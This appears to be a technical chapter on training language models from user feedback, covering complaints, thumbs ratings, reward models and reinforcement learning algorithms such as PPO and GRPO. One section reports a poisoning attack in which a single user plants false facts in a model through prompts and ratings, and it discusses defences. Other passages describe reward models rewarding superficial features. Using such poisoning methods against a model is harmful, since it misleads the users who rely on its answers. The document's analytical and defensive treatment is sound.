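*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that users' complaints are useful and that the usual tests miss the benefit. The researchers first removed complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A model judged that 47.9% of complaints would apply to anybody asking the same question. The researchers then asked a large and a small model to improve 1,000 answers, with and without the complaint. Including the complaint raised the share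 of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

They also inserted errors into good answers, so that they knew exactly what needed fixing. In a subset of these tests, they varied how much the feedback revealed:

| Feedback given | Large model fixed the error | Small model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
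| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A plain thumbs-down is closest to the second row. It helps a little, but much less than an explanation, and this difference supports asking users for a reason.

The researchers then asked a stronger model to judge between the two revisions. In real conversations where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge picked that revision 34% of the time when the large model had written both, and 54% of the time when the small one had. In further tests, a model was worse at recognising a correction when it couldn't have made it itself. The judge also tended to favour changes in style. A company that uses an AI judge to filter its preference pairs could therefore throw away the corrections that would help its model most.

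There are two reasons to be careful with the figures from real conversations. First, a model judged whether each revision fixed the problem, and it agreed only weakly with human reviewers. The kappa score, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. Second, the model mostly checked whether the revision did what the user asked. If a user wrongly insisted that the ferry does run on Sundays, a revision that repeated the error could count as a success.

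The two groups also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to, but they didn't train any models on the repaired answers. Liu and colleagues trained models on repaired answers and then tested them on other questions. AI judges scored those answers too, so they may have missed some of the benefit, but missed corrections are unlikely to explain a drop as large as Mistral's. The evidence best supports using complaints to find and repair mistakes, then checking each repair against a source, such as this year's timetable for the ferry answer, before training on it.

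### Hostile and coordinated ratings

Some people may rate answers dishonestly to change what the model tells others. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed that a single user with no special access could plant false information in a model through prompts and ratings alone. They used small open models and simulated how a company might train on user feedback. When the trained model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it picked the false one more than half the time, up from 5% before training. Its scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem.

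The effect on facts was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. In most of those tests it reverted to the facts it had learned earlier, and even when half of the training examples were hostile, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. The researchers could not test the safeguards of commercial products. But they found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile ratings and much less on their share of the total, so a large company can't rely on its honest users' ratings to cancel out those of a dishonest user.

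Hillel and colleagues call for better cleaning and auditing of feedback data, and several of the steps already described would help. Limits on the number of examples per user and per topic restrict the influence of single accounts and of groups of accounts, respectively. Reviewers can also reject ratings of answers whose content the user dictated, and require a reliable source for any factual claim in a chosen answer. If engineers record which ratings were used in each training run, they can trace a suspicious change to particular ratings and retrain without those ratings, which is easier than removing their influence from finished weights.

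Unlinking feedback from the user's identity, as Anthropic does, protects users' privacy but makes it harder to tell when hundreds of ratings come from one person. A company can apply its per-user limits before removing the identity, or replace the identity with a random code that stays the same for each user.

A person also needs to check unusual rating patterns. If fifty new accounts all give a thumbs-down to the same answer about a ferry in one evening, they could belong to a rival operator or to passengers who have just found no boat at the pier.

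## Training a reward model on comparisons and thumbs

A log of ratings covers a small number of answers that earlier versions of the model wrote. Training needs scores for a great many answers from the current version. Han and colleagues trained their chat models for about 10,000 steps, with 128 examples per step and four candidate answers per example, or roughly five million answers. At a minute per answer, one person would need more than forty years of full-time work to score them.

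Developers therefore train a reward model on the ratings they have and use it to score new answers. People still have to rate some answers, but far fewer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that developers can repeat the process by collecting ratings of the updated language model's answers and refining the reward model with them.

### From a language model to a single score

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Its last layer, the output layer, converts this list into a score for every token that could come next. Engineers replace that layer with a much smaller one that produces a single number. In the simplest version, the new layer multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results:

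score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the list and w₁ to wₙ are the new layer's weights. Engineers use the list from the last token of the answer, because by then the model has processed the question and the whole answer. The new weights start random, so the scores mean nothing until training on ratings adjusts those weights. None of this changes the separate model that writes the answers.

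The reward model can score an answer using only what is in its input. Han and colleagues gave theirs up to ten turns of conversation, the latest question and the answer. A search product should also include the retrieved pages. Without the two ferry timetables, a reward model can't identify the correct answer and can only learn what popular answers tend to look like.

The choice of starting model also matters. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained reward models from several language models and found that the reward models kept many of the strengths of the models they started from. On mathematics, reward models built on a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights beat others built on models with 70 billion.

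### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a person will choose B:

P(B chosen) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as B's lead grows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the user's actual choice:

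loss = −ln P(chosen answer)

Suppose an untrained reward model ranks the ferry answers in the wrong order, scoring A (yes, from the old timetable) at 1.2 and B (no, from the current one) at 0.4. B's score is 0.8 lower, so the formula gives a 31% chance that the user chooses B. The user chose B, so the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17.

The gradient is −0.69 for B's score and +0.69 for A's, where 0.69 is the probability the formula gave to the wrong outcome. Gradient descent therefore raises B's score and lowers A's by equal amounts. If it could change the scores directly, a learning rate of 0.5 would take A to about 0.86 and B to about 0.74. B's chance would rise to 47% and the loss would fall to 0.75. If the user had chosen A instead, the gradients would have had a magnitude of only 0.31, because the reward model already scored A higher.

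Training changes the reward model's weights, which changes the scores it gives. If people keep choosing answers based on current pages, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers that match the newest page in the input. It could also learn to give higher scores to answers with more links, if that pattern fits the comparisons equally well.

The gap between two scores reflects how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. If seven users in ten choose B, the average loss is lowest when B's score is 0.85 higher, because that gap gives B a 70% probability of being chosen. A slight improvement in layout that nearly everyone notices can produce a bigger gap than a serious error that only a few users catch.

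Training on comparisons of answers to the same question doesn't determine how high the scores for that question should be. Adding 100 to both ferry scores gives 101.2 and 100.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability, the loss and the gradient stay the same. A ferry answer with a score of 2 may therefore be better than a recipe with a score of 5, and a single cut-off for "good" answers would be stricter on some questions than on others. This is also why low scores were a poor guide to difficult questions at Meta.

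Nie and colleagues also trained a second type of reward model, which reads two answers together and predicts which one people will choose. It was slightly more accurate on pairs where all three annotators agreed, at 72 to 73% against 71%. But comparing every pair among 64 answers to a question would take 2,016 comparisons, while scoring each answer separately takes 64 scores. They used the single-answer scores for training and both types of model to test the results, so that a fault in one reward model would be easier to spot.

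### Learning from thumbs

A thumbs rating applies to one answer, so engineers train a classifier, which estimates the probability p that the answer will get a thumbs-up. It converts its score s into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^−s). The usual loss is called binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, so one of the two terms is always zero. If the classifier gives answer A a score of 1.2, then p is 0.77. When the ferry user presses thumbs-down, the loss is −ln 0.23, or 1.46, whereas a thumbs-up would have given 0.26. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is p − y, or 0.77, so gradient descent lowers the score.

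Adding 100 to every score would make the classifier predict a thumbs-up with near certainty, whereas it wouldn't change the comparison formula's predictions. The classifier's scores therefore have a fixed meaning, and engineers can compare them across questions, although they predict ratings and don't measure quality.

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained without pairs. They took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if people had chosen it and 0 if they had rejected it. A classifier trained on these single answers was 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a reward model trained on the full comparisons, and the gap became marginal after more than 100,000 examples. This is encouraging for companies that have only thumbs ratings, although users leave most answers unrated and people had judged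 every answer in this dataset.

### What an unrated answer means

Engineers can leave unrated answers out of the training data. The classifier then learns how likely a thumbs-up is among people who rate answers, and these people may not be typical users. Engineers can instead label every answer without a thumbs-up as 0. The classifier then learns the probability that a user both likes the answer and rates it.

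That probability can rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose 90% of users like an answer about ferries, but only one in a thousand of those who like it presses thumbs-up, so its thumbs-up rate is 0.09%. If 60% of users like a birthday poem and three in a thousand of those press thumbs-up, the poem's rate is 0.18%. The classifier would correctly score the poem twice as high, although fewer users liked it.

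In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues propose estimating two probabilities for each answer: that the user liked it, and that a user who liked it would react. Suppose these are 80% and 10% for a ferry answer, and the user didn't react. Of all answers with these probabilities, 92% would get no reaction, including 72% that users liked. The method therefore treats the unrated answer as 78% likely to be good (0.72 divided by 0.92), instead of labelling it 0.

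The two probabilities are difficult to estimate separately. If 8% of answers of some kind get a reaction, users may like 80% of them and react to 10% of those they like, or they may like 10% and react to 80% of those. Reaction counts alone can't distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of who liked what are correct, but those estimates are hard to get right. They report more accurate reward models in experiments that simulated users' silence by hiding ratings from three public datasets. Real users may stay silent for reasons that the simulation didn't include.

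Users' follow-up messages could fill some of the gaps in the ratings. But *WildReward* (2026), which trained reward models on public chatbot conversations, found that about 82% of follow-up messages contained no explicit feedback on the previous answer.

### Scoring the topic instead of the answer

A classifier can predict thumbs ratings fairly well from the question alone, without judging the answer. In the earlier example, recipes get 90% thumbs-up and answers about cancelled ferries get 50%. If each kind makes up half of the rated answers, a classifier that always predicts the overall rate of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. One that predicts 90% for recipes and 50% for ferries has an average loss of 0.51.

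AUROC, a common test, would not reveal the problem. It is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The classifier that looks only at the topic would get 0.74, because many of the random pairs contain a liked recipe and a disliked ferry answer. But it would do no better than chance at choosing between answers A and B to the same ferry question.

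Comparisons avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same question. Anything the reward model adds to a score because of the topic cancels out, just as the extra 100 did, so learning the topic doesn't reduce the loss.

Nie and colleagues found that their models of user reactions could take this shortcut, and that they also relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns. Because users rarely pressed thumbs-up on a clarifying question, the thumbs models also scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. In the ferry case, "Which island do you mean?" could get a low score even when the name fits two islands. Nie and colleagues judged the models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning because of these biases.

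### Meta's love-reaction model

Han and colleagues trained their classifier on heart reactions to Meta's chatbot. They started with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and a million examples. They labeled a message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't.

Only about 0.1% of messages have a heart, so a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time on a random sample by always predicting "no heart". To give the classifier many more positive examples, Han and colleagues added extra messages with hearts until these made up 10% of the data, a technique called upsampling.

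Raising the share of hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10% also makes the predicted probabilities too high, because it multiplies the odds of a heart (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) by 111. A message with a true chance of 0.1% gets a predicted chance of 10%, and one with a true chance of 1% gets 53%. The order stays the same, so the scores can still rank answers. To get realistic probabilities, engineers can divide the predicted odds by 111. Meta reported a mean score of 2.2% for one model's answers, although only about 0.1% of live messages received a heart. Different prompts may account for some of this gap.

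On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier's AUROC was 0.85. It may have scored that high partly by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts, since the test compared messages from different conversations. Its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10), so it wasn't simply giving long answers higher scores.

In a second, more convincing test, Han and colleagues had ten versions of the chatbot's model answer the same 10,000 prompts and calculated each version's average score. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had seen when it tried the versions on live users. Because every version answered the same prompts, differences in topic can't explain the result. Averaging over 10,000 answers also removes much of the noise in individual scores.

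There were only ten versions, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.8 and 0.99. None of the ten had been trained to get hearts, and a model trained on these scores can learn to raise them in ways that users don't like, which may weaken the correlation. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would please users less, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The accuracy check is essential in search because the classifier was poor at recognising false answers. The researchers also warn that some signals are much harder to predict, such as whether users are still active weeks later.

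### Accuracy and ageing

The usual measure of a reward model trained on comparisons is accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. Guessing would get 50%. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. A public model agreed with people on 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, with other questions in between. A proprietary model ranged from 72% to 88%. Even a good reward model can therefore disagree with people on about a quarter of everyday questions, although some of those disagreements will come from human error or taste.

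Accuracy can fall quickly as the product changes. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models between September and December 2024, each on all the annotators' comparisons collected so far. They tested every model on every batch. These are the results for annotators who judged the last reply in a finished conversation:

| Latest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
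|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did well on batches from its training period and much worse on later ones. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, accuracy on later batches was 50 to 55%, which is close to guessing. Retraining with the new batch restored accuracy each time, without making the model worse on older data.

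This is strong evidence that a reward model needs fresh comparisons, but "ageing" may not be quite the right word. The September model lost about 15 points on the October batch and then stayed at roughly the same level, whereas a model slowly going out of date should have kept getting worse. The batches may have differed from one another, for example because newer chat models had written the replies. The annotators were also judging how engaging the replies were, and opinions about that may change faster than judgments about facts such as ferry times.

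A similar drop could still happen in search. Suppose a reward model learns to prefer answers that use the current timetable. After a few rounds of training, nearly all the answers use it, and they differ mainly in whether they mention public holidays. The learned preference no longer helps the reward model rank the answers, and its training data may not include comparisons that test whether it can judge them on holidays.

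### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model is used to improve another model, so it should be judged by how good that other model becomes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the model it trains. The gap depends partly on how a company uses the reward model's scores.

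Accuracy predicts a reward model's performance well when the model only has to pick the best of several finished answers, as in Nakano and colleagues' search system. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers to each question. They also scored the models on their own benchmark, where most questions require finding the best of four answers. These scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers picked from the 16.

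The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those that scored from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark produced similarly good models. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

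Razin, Wang and colleagues offer one explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when it scores above the average for its question, so the size of the differences between scores matters as well as their order. Suppose the language model writes answer A 60% of the time and answer B, which is better, 40% of the time. One reward model scores A at 0.49 and B at 0.51, which puts B 0.012 above the average. Another scores A at 0.1 and B at 0.9, which puts B 0.48 above it. Both rank the pair correctly, but the second pushes the language model towards B 40 times as hard.

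Multiplying all the first model's scores by 40 would help with this pair, but it would also widen every other gap. The reward model's separation of the answers that the language model is likely to write matters relative to its overall range of scores. Razin and colleagues measured this separation as the variance of the scores, after putting all the reward models on the same scale. They proved a lower limit on the time needed for a given improvement. This limit grows as the variance shrinks, doubling when the variance falls to an eighth.

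They also tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion weights, using another reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. A perfectly accurate reward model, built to have small gaps between its scores, improved the language model more slowly than less accurate reward models with wider gaps, some of which ranked the language model's own answers correctly only about two-thirds of the time. Across the reward models in the experiment, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement after one pass through the training questions. For accuracy on answers from other models, the correlation was −0.51, partly because the experiment included the perfectly accurate reward model, a deliberately extreme case. The advantage of wide gaps may not last, though, because with longer training, less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner and could even make the answers worse.

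The variance of the rewards also depends on the language model being trained. A reward model that scores yes and no differently provides little training signal to a language model that always answers no, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

Wider gaps help only if they reflect real differences in quality. In *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a question with several correct answers. One popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both had won titles. Jack Sock, who hadn't won, got −18.8, slightly above Farah's score. A language model trained on these scores would learn to name Djokovic, which does no harm here. In the ferry case, the same fault could teach it to prefer "There are no Sunday sailings" to "The ferry doesn't run on Sundays",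 so that training would go toward wording.

Viswanathan and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring each answer several times with random parts of the reward model switched off, which shows how much the score varies. If two answers' scores differ by less than this variation, the answers go into the same group and get the same reward. In training on instructions and mathematics, the grouped scores were never significantly worse than the original ones and were often much better.

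Some wrong scores can be harmless or even useful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that a scoring error matters little if the answer still scores below average, because training will make that answer less likely anyway. The paper also describes how training can get stuck on vague answers. Suppose a correct ferry answer scores 1, "ask the ferry company" scores 0.8 and a wrong answer scores −1. If the language model gives the vague answer far more often than the correct one, training first makes the vague answer even more common. Soon almost every answer scores 0.8, leaving few differences to learn from. Scoring the vague answer −1 prevents this, even though that score is too low. This would be risky in search, because telling the user to check can be the most honest answer when the only timetable is out of date.

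Shang and colleagues used these ideas to design a measure of accuracy that ignores many harmless errors. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *RLBFF* (2025) puts them at roughly 100 times slower than models that only produce a score. Lai and colleagues trained the same language model with two generative reward models that had almost the same accuracy on one benchmark, 87.9% and 88.5%. The language model kept improving with the first, but with the second its performance on other tests collapsed even though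 its rewards rose.

On another benchmark, the second reward model had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, and the first for 40%. In one example, a judge correctly chose a kind reply to somebody whose presentation had gone badly, but only because the reply used bullet points. A model trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points. For the ferry pair, a reward model might choose B because it has more links. Two reward models are too few to prove that bad reasons caused the collapse, and Lai and colleagues relied on another AI model to judge the reasons. But when they trained reward models to give sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, the language models trained with those reward models also improved.

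A reward model's accuracy still matters. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trained AI agents to protect private information, found that a reward model barely better than guessing made the agent worse. A larger reward model can also help. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a reward model of 7 billion weights tended to make answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable and gave better results.

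For a search team, the most useful accuracy test would use new answers from its current model, include the retrieved pages, and have a person check the facts. A short training run would then show whether using the reward model's scores improves the answers. Malik and colleagues recommend using the recipe behind a benchmark's top reward model to build a new one from the same family as the language model it will help train, rather than simply downloading the top one.

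## Updating the model with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to change the model that writes the answers, which researchers call the policy during training. The policy writes several answers to a question. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

Reinforcement learning usually doesn't use the answer that a user rated. The policy writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. A user's thumbs-down may have helped train the reward model months ago, and it affects the new answers only through these scores. A single thumbs-down can therefore shift only very slightly how the reward model scores thousands of similar answers, and it can't delete a particular sentence from the model.

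### One training step

Suppose the input contains the ferry question and both timetables, and the policy writes four answers. The reward model scores each one, and the training software turns the scores into advantages:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "No", with a link to this winter's timetable | 0.9 | 1.57 |
| "No", with no link | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Please check with the ferry company" | 0.4 | −0.39 |
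| "Yes", with a link to last winter's timetable | 0.2 | −1.18 |

The advantage is how many standard deviations an answer's reward is above or below the group's average. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.255, so the best answer's advantage is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.255, or 1.57. Training raises the probability of that answer and lowers the probability of the last two. The downward push on the wrong "Yes" is three times as strong as the one on the vague reply.

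The plain "No" is correct, but its advantage is zero because its score is exactly average. If the policy hadn't written the answer with the link, the other three would have averaged 0.37 and the plain "No" would have had a positive advantage. Once most answers link to the current timetable, the plain "No" will score below average and training will make it less likely.

The software adds up these pushes over many questions, moves the weights a little, and has the policy answer the next batch. *Search-R1* (2025) trained small Qwen models to use a search engine in 500 such steps, with a learning rate of one millionth. In the runs that used group averages, the policy wrote five answers to each question.

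### The policy gradient

The update follows from a short piece of calculus. The aim is to raise the average reward:

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, r(y) is that answer's reward, and the sum covers every possible answer. Only π depends on the policy's weights, so the gradient is Σ r(y) ∇π(y), where ∇ means "the gradient of". Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible answers. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ln π(y), which gives:

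∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ln π(y)

This is an average over answers that the policy itself writes, so engineers can estimate it from a sample. The term ∇ln π(y) is the direction to move the weights to make answer y more likely, and the reward sets the size of the change. Because the reward enters only as a number, it can come from a reward model, a click or a program that checks the answer, and engineers don't need to calculate how it would vary with the weights.

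The formula can be applied to the toy model with one weight, w, which gives "No" a probability of 0.4 and "Yes" 0.6. Suppose "No" has a reward of 0.9 and "Yes" has a reward of 0.2. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.6 for "No" and −0.4 for "Yes", so a sampled "No" pushes w by 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and a sampled "Yes" pushes it by 0.2 × −0.4, or −0.08. The average push is 0.168, which makes "No" more likely. However, each sampled "Yes" pushes w in the wrong direction, making "Yes" more likely, because even the bad answer has a positive reward.

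Subtracting a baseline from the reward solves this. In the toy example, the baseline is the average reward, 0.48. A sampled "No" then pushes w by 0.42 × 0.6, or 0.252, and a sampled "Yes" pushes it by −0.28 × −0.4, or 0.112. The average push is still 0.168, but both samples now push w in the right direction, and the estimate is much less noisy. The average push doesn't change because the probabilities always add up to 1, so subtracting the same amount from every reward has no net effect.

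An advantage is a reward minus its baseline. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), the common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and how they keep each update from changing the model too much.

### PPO and clipping

The formula is valid only for answers written by the current policy. After one gradient step the policy has changed, and the answers in the batch are slightly out of date. Writing answers takes a lot of computing time, though, so engineers often want to take several steps with the same batch. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on human feedback, makes this possible by tracking a ratio for every token:

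ratio = probability under the current policy / probability when the policy wrote the answer

Multiplying the advantage by this ratio corrects for the change in the policy. The correction becomes unreliable when the ratio is far from 1, so PPO limits how far it counts. With the common setting of 0.2, the objective for each token is:

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

Here A is the advantage, and "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose "No" had a probability of 0.40 when the policy wrote the best ferry answer. Once training has raised that probability above 0.48, the ratio exceeds 1.2 and the objective is flat, so the token's gradient from this batch is zero. If updates for other questions have instead lowered the probability to 0.30, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient raises the probability as usual.

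The limit is proportional to a token's probability, so it is strictest for rare tokens. If a token starts with a probability of 0.01, the update stops raising it at 0.012, even if that token would have led to a correct answer. Lambert describes two newer methods that address this kind of problem. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, and CISPO caps the ratio but still gives every token a gradient.

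Clipping also often has no effect in practice. On the first step with a new batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so there is nothing to clip, and Lambert reports that many developers take only one step per batch. The developers of Tülu 3 took four steps per batch for their smaller models but only one for the largest, to keep training stable.

PPO gets its baseline from a value model, another language model that predicts the final reward from the text so far. This allows a different baseline at every token, but engineers have to train the value model alongside the policy and keep both in memory.

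### GRPO and the KL penalty

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs no value model. It uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as the baseline, as in the ferry table. The full procedure for one question is:

1. Sample a group of G answers from the policy and score them.
2. Give each answer the advantage A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
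3. For every token in an answer, compute the ratio and the clipped objective, using that answer's advantage.
4. Average over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers in the group.
5. Subtract β × KL, and move the weights in the direction that raises the result.

The KL penalty in the last step limits how far the policy moves from the reference model in total, while clipping limits only the changes made since the policy generated the current batch. KL is the average of ln(policy probability / reference probability) over answers the policy generates. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. In the toy example, if the reference model gives "No" a probability of 0.4, a policy that gives it 0.7 has a KL of 0.18, and one that gives it 0.95 has a KL of 0.70.

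Engineers choose β to set how heavily the model is penalized for changing. With rewards of 0.9 for "No" and 0.2 for "Yes", a β of 0.5 makes 0.73 the best probability for "No", because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the best probability above 0.99. *Search-R1* used 0.001, which allows very large changes.

The penalty does not depend on whether an answer is right, so it slows good changes as well as bad ones. The argument for it is that a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and the reference model writes similar answers. Lambert notes that many developers have dropped the penalty for tasks such as mathematics, where a program checks the result. With user ratings, the reward is only a prediction of what people would like, so there is good reason to keep the penalty. Nie and colleagues at Meta kept it but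 let the reference model change slowly by averaging the weights of earlier checkpoints, so that the policy could still change a lot over time.

GRPO can exaggerate small differences between scores. Suppose four ferry answers score 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, differing only in wording. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these scores into advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a difference that may be noise affects the update almost as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. A variant named Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the advantages are only 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01. But according to Lambert, this also gives less weight to hard questions that only one or two answers in a large group get right, and those questions can be especially useful.

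Averaging over an answer's tokens also has a side effect. If two wrong answers have the same advantage, but one has 20 tokens and the other has 200, each token in the longer answer gets a tenth of the weight in the update. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by the same fixed length for every answer.

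### How much the algorithm matters

In *Search-R1*, GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its rewards collapsed in long runs while PPO's stayed stable. *Search-R1* compared the two methods on four starting models, measuring the share of test questions where the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer. GRPO scored about one percentage point higher on three of the models. On the fourth, PPO scored 43.1% and GRPO scored 35.0%.

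Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, got better results from RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), an older and simpler method. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, which gives the ferry answers advantages of 0.53, 0, −0.13 and −0.40. Each advantage is 4/3 of the answer's distance from the full group's average, so the ranking and proportions are the same as in GRPO. The important difference was that the researchers took only one step with each batch, so every answer came from the current policy. They also tried Dr. GRPO and found no clear gain over GRPO, which suggests that using answers from the current policy caused the improvement. They tested only one model, with 7 billion weights, for at most 320 steps, so longer runs or larger models might behave differently.

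These projects used questions with known answers. Nie and colleagues instead compared algorithms on real users, in an A/B test of two versions of Meta's character model. They trained both versions from the same checkpoint on the same data, one with GRPO and the other with online DPO. In online DPO, the policy writes fresh answers, but training uses only which of two is better, not by how much. The GRPO version had 1.52% higher engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people use the product. Nie and colleagues think GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the answers. They add that other choices can matter more than the algorithm, and their results on fresh data support this.

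### Questions that give no signal

If all four ferry answers score 0.7, the average is also 0.7, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the weights. This happens whether the answers are all excellent or all wrong.

The chance that all four answers in a group get the same score depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the score depends only on whether the answer is yes or no, and "No" is correct. A model that answers "No" 40% of the time will give four matching answers in about 16% of groups. Once training has raised that share to 95%, about 81% of groups match. A question therefore contributes less to training as the model learns it, and engineers who keep using the same questions end up using most of their computing time on answers from which the model learns nothing.

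Wan and colleagues found that, for a considerable fraction of their questions, the model's answers were always right or always wrong. They had the model answer each question 256 times and kept the questions it got right between 2.5% and 10% of the time, or up to 50% in the easier of their two question sets. This left 5,512 questions. The model trained on this selection, from which the researchers had also removed faulty questions, did better than the one trained on the full set.

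Product teams often have no correct answers to count, but they can select questions by the variance of the reward model's scores, as Meta did. High variance means large differences from the group average, so group-based training can learn from these questions. But Nie and colleagues reported no A/B test of this method alone, and it could also select the questions on which the reward model is least consistent.

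### One score for every token

A reward model gives one score to a whole answer, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token in it. If the model wrongly answers "Yes, the ferry runs on Sundays, according to the winter timetable", training lowers the probability of "Yes" and also of "the", "ferry" and "timetable", even though those words didn't make the answer wrong.

Averaging corrects much of this. The advantages of the four ferry answers add up to zero, as they always do in GRPO. If all four answers had opened with "According to", the pushes on those two words would have cancelled out, apart from differences in answer length. The probabilities of words common to good and bad answers therefore change little, while "Yes" becomes less likely because it appears mostly in bad answers. Over thousands of questions, harmless words receive small and mostly random pushes.

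A habit that often accompanies good answers is harder to separate from them. If the policy tends to write "Great question!" before its most careful answers, training will reinforce the greeting along with the care. A similar effect may have contributed to a result at Meta. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to earlier messages in the conversations, whose style the policy tends to copy, and they now clean those messages before training. But training also reinforced the emojis in high-scoring replies, even though they hadn't affected the scores.

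The problem grows with the length of the output. A search model might write an excellent query, find this winter's timetable, and then misread it. One low score for the final answer makes the excellent query less likely as well.

PPO's value model can assign credit more precisely. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.48 before the first word of the ferry answer and 0.2 after "Yes". If the final reward is 0.2, "Yes" gets an advantage of 0.2 − 0.48, or −0.28, and later words get roughly zero because the prediction was already right. This works only if the predictions are accurate, and Lambert says researchers have not settled on the best way to train value models for language.

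Another option is to score each step separately, such as the search query, the choice of page and the final answer. In GRPO's version of this, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that follow it. However, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the whole answer doesn't provide a score for each step. Letting users rate each source separately would produce feedback closer to what this method needs.

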